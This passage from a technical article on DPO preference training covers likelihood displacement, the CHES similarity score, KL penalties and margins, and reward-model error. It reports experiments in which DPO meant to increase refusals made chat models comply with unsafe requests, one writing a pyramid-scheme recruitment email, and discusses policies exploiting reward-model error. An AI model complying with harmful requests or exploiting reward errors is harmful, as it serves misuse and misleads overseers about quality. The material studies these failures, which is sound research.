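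The imbalance between the two sides is real, but much smaller than the ratio of probabilities suggests. Suppose a preferred token has probability 0.9 and a dispreferred token, in another context, has probability 0.001. The probabilities differ by a factor of 900, but the push on each token's own score is proportional to 1 − p. That is 0.1 for the preferred token and 0.999 for the dispreferred one, so the dispreferred token's score is pushed about ten times as hard.

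The same mix-up affects Yan and colleagues' comparison of DPO with reward models. They conclude that RLHF avoids the 3D properties because a reward model's loss is equally steep in the rewards of both responses. But DPO's loss is also equally steep in its own implicit rewards, the log-ratios times β. A more important difference is that probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one must raise at least one other, and rewards have no such constraint.

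Cho and colleagues make a sounder point about where DPO can end up. The loss approaches its minimum as π− goes to zero, whatever positive value π+ has. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, both the preferred and dispreferred responses became less likely. They take the fall in the pair's combined probability as a sign that probability moved to responses outside the data. That fall is not very informative, because two particular long responses hold almost none of the total probability even before training.

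Yan and colleagues observed probability shifting to responses absent from the data in a network small enough to track in full, with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. The preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it. The toy model's guarantee did not apply because the network shared its parameters across prompts. The shift was mild when the preferred and dispreferred responses both started out fairly likely, with a probability of 0.12 each.

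Their experiments on mathematics problems give mixed support to the idea that pushing down unlikely responses does the most harm. They trained Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters, with dispreferred answers written either by the model itself or by Qwen1.5-7B, and GPT-4 graded the trained models' solutions from 1 to 5. When the 13-billion-parameter model had written the preferred answers, it earned full marks on 37% of problems if it had also written the dispreferred ones and on 28% if Qwen had, compared with 32% before DPO. With preferred answers from the dataset, the figures were 33% and 27%. The larger model gained less from its own dispreferred answers in the first case (47% against 44%) and did worse with them in the second (44% against 47%). The two sets of dispreferred answers also differ in content and quality, so even the clear result for the smaller model may not be due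 to their probability alone.

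## When does the preferred response lose probability too, and when is that harmful?

A preferred response loses probability when training to lower the dispreferred response also lowers the preferred one, by more than training raises it directly. The harm depends on which responses gain probability instead. Razin and colleagues call this drop, known as likelihood displacement, *benign* if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. Both kinds can occur even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-word answers.

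### One prompt, one-word answers

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, interference between training pairs, or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment without most of these complications. They showed a model a statement and asked whether it would say something like that, which it answered with a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt and one pair of words, such as "No" preferred over "Never". They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded any run whose loss rose at any step.

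The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | no, Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
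| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in the preferred response's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because Llama's probability moved from "Yes" to "yes" and to versions with a leading space, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. When the preferred and dispreferred words were similar, however, words of opposite meaning gained probability. In OLMo-1B, for example, five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average.

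By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that gained most, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. In Gemma and Llama, too, the wrong answers gained mostly in the first few steps, and only in a minority of runs. But an ordinary DPO run trains on each pair only once or a few times, so it may end before the error corrects itself.

The supervised fine-tuning wasn't essential either. Without it, the probability of "Yes" had still risen 0.40 by step 5 in seven of ten Gemma runs trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The IPO loss also produced the effect, and in OLMo-1B the probability of "Yes" was still up by 0.50 at step 25.

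### When the spill-over wins

Write g+ and g− for the gradients of log π(y+|x) and log π(y−|x), and ⟨a, b⟩ for the dot product of two vectors, which is large when they are long and point the same way. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g+ − g−, so log π(y+|x) changes in proportion to

⟨g+, g+ − g−⟩ = ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩.

Here ‖g+‖² is the effect of pushing the preferred response up, and ⟨g+, g−⟩ is the effect on the preferred response of pushing the dispreferred one down. The preferred response loses probability if the second effect is larger, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g− to be longer than g+.

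Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured these gradients on UltraFeedback test pairs for a Llama-3-8B model before DPO. The dot product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. Some spill-over is therefore normal, but the preferred response loses probability only when the dot product exceeds ‖g+‖². After DPO, the average log-probability of preferred responses had also dropped on the test set, so displacement extends beyond the training data.

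Similar preferred and dispreferred responses cause trouble only when they still differ enough to give training a signal. One of the UltraFeedback pairs that Yang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem has "Female." as both responses. The gradients of identical responses cancel, so this pair has no effect on the model.

Razin and colleagues traced the spill-over to the geometry of the model's last layer. The network computes a vector h, the *hidden embedding*, from the prompt. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector W, and the token's score before the softmax is ⟨W, h⟩. If training can change only the output vectors, the model behaves like the earlier toy model, and the preferred token can't lose probability. Training a real network also changes h, which changes the score of every token.

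For a single prompt with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues treat h and the output vectors as quantities that training adjusts directly. The rate of change of log π(y+|x) is then proportional to

(1 − π+)·‖W+‖² + π−·‖W−‖² + (1 − π+ + π−)·‖h‖²
− (1 − π+ + π−)·⟨W+, W−⟩ − Σ π(z)·⟨W_z, W+ − W−⟩,

where the sum runs over all other tokens z. The first line is never negative. In the second line, the preferred token loses more if its output vector aligns with that of the dispreferred token, or if other likely tokens align with the difference W+ − W−. Training moves h along this difference, so the other tokens that gain most are the ones whose output vectors align with it best.

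An example with two coordinates shows how training on a comparison between "No" and "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes". Let the first coordinate measure how affirmative a word is, and let h = (0, 1).

| | Output vector | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−4, 2) | 0.787 | 0.639 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (−8, 0) | 0.107 | 0.029 |
| Yes | (4, 0) | 0.107 | 0.332 |

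"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so the difference between their vectors, (4, 2), points towards affirmation, where "Yes" also lies. The five terms of the formula come to 4.3 + 6.8 + 0.3 − 10.2 − 1.7 = −0.5, so "No" loses probability. The last column shows the result of a step of size 0.05, which moves h to (0.2, 1.1) and slightly shifts the output vectors of "No" and "Never". "No" goes from 7 to 22 times as likely as "Never", so the loss improves, but the probability of "Yes" triples.

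The output vectors of real models have a similar geometry. In all six combinations of model and word pair that Razin and colleagues measured, most of W+ − W− was perpendicular to the preferred word's own vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the part along "No" only 0.16. Most of the movement of h is then in directions unrelated to the preferred word, and it can make words that are unrelated or opposite in meaning more likely. The formula describes a single moment of training, so it doesn't predict how long such a shift lasts.

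Training on pairs from other prompts can make the preferred response's probability fall further. This is expected when one prompt's preferred token is another's dispreferred token. It can also happen when the two pairs share no tokens, if the other pair's preferred token is already more likely than its dispreferred one on the first prompt. Training then raises that preferred token's probability on both prompts and lowers the probability of all other tokens.

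### A score for whole responses

In a longer response the context grows with every token, and each position has its own hidden embedding. Let S+ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, and S− the same sum for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

CHES = ⟨S+, S−⟩ − ‖S+‖².

This score has the same form as the gradient condition, with the sign reversed. The term ⟨S+, S−⟩ estimates how much pushing the dispreferred response down also lowers the preferred one. The term ‖S+‖² estimates how much the upward pushes on the preferred response's tokens reinforce one another. A high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability.

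CHES simplifies the full formula, in which each pair of positions has a weight between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions, and the output vectors of the first tokens also matter. CHES sets every weight to one and ignores the output vectors. Razin and colleagues justify this by noting that about 69% of the weights are positive in practice. With this simplification, scoring a whole dataset requires only one pass through the model and no training.

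To test the score, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset for one epoch of DPO. The higher a subset's percentile, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring subsets the preferred responses gained probability. Two other measures of similarity were poor predictors of this: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. The results were similar with IPO and with AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset.

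The score also depends heavily on length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a preferred response of a tokens and a dispreferred one of b tokens would have a CHES score of a·(b − a). That is 10,000 if the preferred response has 100 tokens and the other 200, and −20,000 if the lengths are swapped. Real models are not so far from this, since over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings are positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In one of the dataset's highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response has 210 tokens and the dispreferred one has 425. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the dispreferred one is a 16-token non-answer. The difference in length might therefore predict much of the displacement by itself, but Razin and colleagues did not include it among the measures they compared with CHES.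 To filter data, they used a version of the score that replaces the sums with averages, which removes most of this bias.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

Displacement did serious damage when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred over compliant responses. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred response.

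After one epoch of DPO, the models refused much less often on these same prompts:

- Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%
- Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Training therefore mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". In one example, Llama had refused twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. Each model had written both responses itself just before training, so this kind of failure can also occur with on-policy data.

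When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses complied, refusals became rarer, as they did after training on pairs of refusals alone. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that probability moves away from whatever kind of response the pairs contain. If that were so, refusals should have become more common. The direction of the shift evidently depends on more than the meaning of the two responses, and Razin and colleagues say that for long responses it is hard to predict in general. They also used the highest of five learning rates at which the loss still fell, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

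They compared two remedies. One adds a supervised term, −λ·log π(y+|x), to the loss, which directly rewards making the preferred response more likely. The other keeps the loss unchanged and trains only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. They also tried human-labelled pairs that each contained one refusal and one compliant answer, both written by other models. The table shows the change in the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

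| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| With supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with supervised term |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |

The supervised term stopped the displacement completely, but filtering increased refusals more, even though the preferred responses' probability still fell by most of the amount it had fallen before. Under filtering, that probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. Preventing the fall in likelihood is therefore not the same as getting the desired behaviour.

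Filtering worked because it left mostly pairs that contrasted a refusal with compliance. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, so it removed most of them. But 5% of the training set is only about 18 pairs, so some of the benefit may come from training less. A random subset of the same size would have been a useful comparison. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more caused refusals to drop again.

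### Displacement in models that improve

DPO has improved many chat models despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is usually harmful. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* gives recent figures for three models after one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback. The chat score is a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

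| | Chat score before DPO | Chat score after DPO | Change on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | −3.3 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | −1.6 |

All three models got better at chat and, on average, somewhat worse on the other tests. Results varied widely between those tests. Llama gained 4.7 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but lost 9.6 on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning. These figures don't establish how much of the loss is due to displacement.

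The same paper examines where in a response the probability is lost. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens rose or fell by less than 2.5. The largest drop in each response, however, was typically about 10, which makes that token roughly 22,000 times less likely. A few such drops can dominate the change in the response's total log-probability. If one token in a 200-token response falls by 10 and each of the others rises by 0.03, the whole response becomes more than 50 times less likely.

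*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* takes the concentration of probability losses in a few tokens as the reason DPO can improve a model's output while lowering the likelihood of preferred responses. This is plausible, because losing one particular wording often does no harm if the model has other good ways to continue. But a single token can also decide what a response does. If the token that loses the most probability is the "cannot" in "I cannot help with that", the model may comply instead of refusing.

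The task matters for the same reason. An open-ended question usually has many good answers, so probability lost by one has a fair chance of moving to another. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions, and Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement on such problems is catastrophic. They suggest this may explain earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

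Forcing up the probability of preferred responses can also do harm. When *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* added a supervised term to DPO, Llama's chat score fell to 4.1%, from 18.8% before any preference training. But Mistral scored 20.1% and gained 3.9 points on the other tests.

### Should similar pairs be dropped?

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that similar pairs are harmful under DPO but useful under a different loss, so removing them may not be the best response even if they cause displacement. They call a pair difficult if its two responses have nearly the same rating in the dataset. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the results got steadily worse as the rating gap shrank.

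MixDPO first runs DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from easiest to hardest. It then does supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, which doesn't directly push any response down. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO and SelectiveDPO, which drops the difficult pairs.

| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
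|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts. It was also sensitive to the gap threshold below which it uses supervised fine-tuning. With a threshold of 1.5, which covered about half the dataset, the length-adjusted score dropped to 3.8%, roughly where the model had started. Imitating the preferred responses in difficult pairs can evidently help, but not when it is applied to too much of the dataset.

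This does not quite test the idea that similar pairs cause displacement. Two responses can have equal ratings and nothing else in common, and Pang and colleagues did not select pairs by hidden embeddings. A small rating gap also makes the label more likely to be wrong, which would hurt DPO even if no preferred response lost probability.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object to filtering for a different reason. A pair of similar responses still contains information about which one is better, and both filtering and plain imitation discard it. Their method tries small random changes to the model and favours those that make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, so it can learn from the comparison without following the DPO gradient on that pair. They report higher win rates than existing methods across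 several model families.

How much useful information filtering discards depends on what the developer wants to teach. In the refusal experiment, the discarded pairs mostly compared one refusal with another, so the choice between them hardly mattered. The case for dropping similar pairs is weaker when the aim is to teach fine distinctions between good answers. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction following.

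## Does the KL term in the DPO loss keep the model near its starting point?

DPO does not reliably keep the model near its starting point. It takes β and π_ref from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss uses log-ratios only for responses in the dataset and never measures how far the model's own outputs have moved. RLHF does measure this, but some large changes in behaviour still incur only a small KL penalty.

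### What the penalty costs

As the first section showed, KL(π‖π_ref) barely penalises suppressing a response. Suppose training removes a response that had probability 0.01 and spreads that probability over the others in proportion to their probabilities. Each of the others becomes 1/0.99 times as likely, so the KL is log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Removing responses that hold half of the reference model's probability gives a KL of only log 2, about 0.69 nats. KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the arguments, would be infinite if training completely removed even one response.

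Making a rare response common costs more, but still not much. If a response goes from one in a million to one half and all the others shrink in proportion, the KL is

0.5·log(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5·log(0.5) ≈ 6.6 − 0.3, or about 6.2 nats.

At β = 0.05, raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half incurs a KL penalty of 0.31 units of reward. The exact RLHF optimum makes this change if the response's reward is 0.69 higher than the rest, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means it wins two comparisons out of three. A reward model could easily make an error of that size.

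The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so raising a probability from one in a billion to one half would add 9.7 nats. A particular long text can be far rarer. Raising a text with probability 8 × 10⁻³¹ to one half adds about 34 nats, a penalty of 1.7 units of reward at β = 0.05. But a bad habit, such as padding every answer, can appear in very many different texts. If training raises them all in proportion, the KL divergence depends only on their combined probability, which may not be small.

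### A limit that holds only for the optimum

The penalty does limit how far the exact optimum can be from the reference model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a short proof. The reference model has a KL of zero from itself, so its value under the RLHF objective is just its expected reward. The optimum must do at least as well, and therefore

KL(π_opt‖π_ref) ≤ Δr/β,

where Δr is the optimum's gain in expected reward. In the three-response example from the first section, the gain at β = 0.25 is 1.44, which gives a limit of 5.8. The actual KL is 2.0. If all learned rewards lie between −R and R, the gain cannot exceed 2R, so the KL is at most 2R/β, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) also show in *The Importance of Online Data*.

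This limit does not apply to DPO, even though DPO's derivation starts from the same optimum. DPO's rewards are its own log-ratios times β, and these are unbounded. The loss can also have many minimisers, most of which are not the RLHF optimum for any sensible reward.

### Margins without a limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how the KL constraint can lose all effect. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the Bradley–Terry formula can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss, −log σ(β·m), then keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite m minimises it for any positive β. In the limit, the losing response has probability zero, even if β is very large.

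More generally, if y+ wins a fraction p of its recorded comparisons with y−, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(β·m) = p, so

m = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

IPO's squared error, in its original form, is (m − 1/(2β))². For two responses, the best margin is then (2p − 1)/(2β), which is never more than 1/(2β). (The summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues scaled β differently, so their target was 1/β.) At β = 0.1, the two losses give these margins:

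| Observed win rate of y+ | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

A margin of 46 means that the probability of y+ relative to y− has grown by a factor of about 10²⁰. A margin of 5 means a factor of about 150. Raising β tenfold divides every finite margin in the table by ten, but the infinite margin remains infinite.

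The last row is the usual case, because most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the observed win rate is 100%. If judges would prefer y+ 80% of the time, the correct DPO margin is 13.9, but a single label favouring y+ pushes the margin towards infinity. Even with three independent labels, all three would favour y+ about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three options, A, B and C. They compared each pair once, and A beat both B and C, while B beat C. The policy trained with DPO ended up always choosing A at every β they tried. With IPO, a large β kept the policy close to the reference model.

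*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to a whole dataset. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that training can adjust each response's probability separately. A policy then reaches the lowest possible DPO loss if it gives zero probability to every dispreferred response and any positive probability, however small, to every preferred one. Such a policy can therefore put almost all its probability on responses outside the data. β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but it "cannot alter the final destination". Real networks share parameters between responses, so the second assumption is not strictly true, but the comparisons still constrain them only loosely.

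RLHF trains its reward model with the same logarithmic loss as DPO, so fitting preference data that agree perfectly would also require infinite rewards. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model and never fit it perfectly. The learned rewards stay finite, and the KL penalty in the second stage can balance them. DPO loses this protection because it merges the two stages.

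IPO restores a finite margin, but *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the target margin is the same for every pair, so training pushes too hard when the preference is weak and too little when it is clear. IPO also doesn't control the KL. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider three responses, equally likely under the reference model, of which the data compare only the first two. With a target margin of 5, a policy with probabilities of 0.9833, 0.0066 and 0.0101 has the same IPO loss as one with 0.0099, 0.0001 and 0.9900, apart from rounding. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) draws the same conclusion about real datasets, which almost never contain enough comparisons to determine every response's probability.

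### What β does in practice

These arguments concern the minimum of the loss, but real training stops well before reaching it, so β still has a large effect on the final model. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the models' length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.

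| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate output |

The best values of β were well below the common default of 0.1, but not far above the value at which one model broke down completely. With a smaller β, more tokens also had very large changes in probability.

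Lowering β can let the model move further from the reference, as loosening a KL constraint would, but Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that this relationship reverses if β is small enough. He trained Qwen3-4B on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest values of β the model hardly moved from the reference.

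The reason is that β also multiplies the gradient, whose strength is β·σ(−β·m). Suppose training effectively stops once this falls below some threshold τ, because of noise, a falling learning rate or simply the end of the run. The final margin is then

m = log(β/τ − 1)/β, for β above 2τ.

When β is below 2τ, the initial push is too weak to move the model. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ, and declines as β increases further. This matches the shape Kruzhilov measured, although he estimated τ from the same runs. AdamW, the optimiser most developers use, rescales gradients and hides much of the effect until β is very small.

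In the usual range, a larger β does tend to keep the model closer to π_ref, but it does so by making the push fade sooner. How far the model moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The loss doesn't measure that distance, because it depends only on the product β·m. Kruzhilov found runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL differed several-fold.

### The same loss from a weaker penalty

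Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a much weaker aim than keeping the policy close to π_ref overall. They replace the KL penalty, which sums π·log(π/π_ref) over all possible responses to a prompt, with a sum over only the responses in the dataset, usually two per prompt. Their Lemma 1 states that this weaker penalty leads to exactly the same DPO loss.

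The proof relies on the fact that, at an optimum, shifting a little probability between y+ and y− cannot improve the objective. This requires

r(x, y+) − β·log(π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)) = r(x, y−) − β·log(π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x)),

whether or not the penalty covers any other response. Rearranging gives the reward difference that DPO puts into the Bradley–Terry formula. The rest of the penalty has no part in the derivation.

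Yet the two penalties can have very different optima. Under the weaker one, every response in the data, including the preferred one, ends up with at most 1/e (37%) of its reference probability (Lemma 2). This holds if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability and at least one response outside the data has a learned reward as high as any in it. Pipano and colleagues consider the second assumption mild, since nearly all possible responses are outside the data.

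The factor 1/e is where a response's term in the penalty is lowest. If a response has t times its reference probability, its term is π_ref·t·log t, which reaches its minimum at t = 1/e and is negative there. In the full KL, positive terms from the responses that gain probability outweigh the negative ones. If the sum leaves those responses out, lowering a response to 1/e of its reference probability reduces the penalty, and the probability it loses can go to an unseen response without increasing it. A lower reward can push the original response's probability down further.

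The table shows an example with β = 0.1. The unseen response has the same reward as the preferred one, but the reference model produces it only once in a million samples.

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum with full penalty | Optimum with penalty on data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 2 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0037 |
| Dispreferred response | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 |
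| Unseen response | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9963 |
| All others | 0 | 0.98 | 0.0000002 | 0 |
| Margin | | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| DPO loss | | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 4.6 | 13.8 |

Both optima have the same margin and the same loss, but at one the model produces the preferred response almost every time, and at the other it almost always produces a response that no judge has seen. DPO also has no separate reward model that could have given this response a high score.

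The lemmas don't predict that a DPO run will reach the last column. The policy with the full penalty minimises the loss just as well, and where training ends up depends on the starting point, the network and the optimiser. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves training dynamics out. What they do rule out is any guarantee of closeness based on the loss alone. (They also propose a loss called SquaredPO, whose penalty is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability.)

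Guo, Li and Chen (2025) locate the missing restraint more exactly in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They split the DPO loss into a part that pursues the preferences and a part that resists change. For a single labelled pair, this amounts to

−log σ(β·m) = log 2 − β·m/2 + D(β·m),

where D is the KL divergence of a fair coin from a coin that lands heads with probability σ(β·m). The middle term rewards a wider margin with a constant slope of one half in β·m. D pulls the margin back towards zero, but its slope only approaches one half and never reaches it, so the pull is always weaker than the push. This is the unbounded margin again. If training evaluated D on every possible pair of responses, it would be zero only for a policy identical to π_ref. On labelled pairs alone, it restrains nothing but their margins.

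Pipano and colleagues also tracked individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three. If the loss pulled responses back towards their reference probabilities, more of them would probably recover. The figure was only 36% in a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, so the steady decline is not universal.

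### Measuring the penalty on fresh outputs

RLHF applies the penalty to responses that the current policy generates. If the policy in the last column of the table generated the unseen response during RLHF, the response's log-ratio would be 13.8, and at β = 0.1 the penalty would subtract 1.38 from its reward. The more often the policy generated the response, the more often training would apply the penalty. DPO could penalise the response's log-ratio only if the response were in its dataset, and then only relative to the log-ratio of the other response in the pair.

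Song and colleagues tested DPO with such a penalty. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL term estimated on fresh samples, which need no labels or reward model. They trained Pythia models for one epoch on Reddit summaries. Win rates measure how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

| | KL with DPO | KL with HyPO | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with HyPO |
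|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.9 | 27.1 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 69.0 | 49.0 | 44.4% | 50.5% |

The KL fell by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and quality improved. This is fairly direct evidence that the constraint inside the DPO loss had allowed a good deal of avoidable drift. Each setting had only three runs, and the smaller model's win rate varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the gain in quality is less certain than the drop in KL.

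Training a model on its own fresh responses can also restrain it without a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several fresh responses to each prompt, on a task where outputs must follow a strict format. DPO became unreliable at low β. With GRPO, outputs followed the format every time, even at β = 0, because each malformed output immediately received a reward of −1. This works only for faults that the reward penalises, and format is much easier to check than answer quality.

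### A small KL with a large error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that measuring the KL properly still doesn't guarantee that the policy improves. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

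If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL. To construct one, Kwa and colleagues take the responses with rewards above a very high threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward. Suppose, for instance, that the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10:

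- With t = 10,000, such responses go from one in 10¹² to one in 1,000, and the KL is about 0.02 nats.
- With t = 1,000,000, they go from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, and the KL is about 0.0003 nats.

Both policies gain at least 10 units of learned reward, yet they behave almost exactly like the reference model nearly all the time. True quality hardly changes unless it is heavy-tailed too. If the learned reward had a light tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats for either policy.

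By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality itself is unbounded and light-tailed. The independence assumption matters. If errors are large for middling responses and absent for excellent ones, the highest learned rewards go almost entirely to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

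Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed rewards. Most of the reward distributions were close to normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence, which is very little gain for so much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse cases.

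The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and training might never find one. A developer can rule them out with a bounded reward, though this may distort tasks where rare, very large gains or losses matter. The more immediate problem is probably dependence between error and quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

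## Why is a KL penalty too weak when the data cover few responses?

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely training makes a response, while the error in the learned reward can grow far faster. The comparisons contain little evidence about rare responses, so a policy can shift to responses whose learned rewards are badly wrong and incur only a small penalty. A few missing or unlucky comparisons are enough to cause this, even without the heavy-tailed errors described in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

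### Coverage

The *sample complexity* of a method is the number of comparisons it needs before its policy's expected true reward, V(π), comes within ε of a chosen competitor's. V(π) does not include the KL penalty. The competitor can be any fixed policy, such as the best one the network can represent or one that always gives a common, decent answer.

The number depends on how well the data cover the competitor. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a *coverage coefficient*,

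C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

This assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. If another model generated them, its probabilities replace those of π_ref. The coefficient is 1 for the reference model and 1/p for a policy that always gives the same response, where p is the probability of that response under the reference model.

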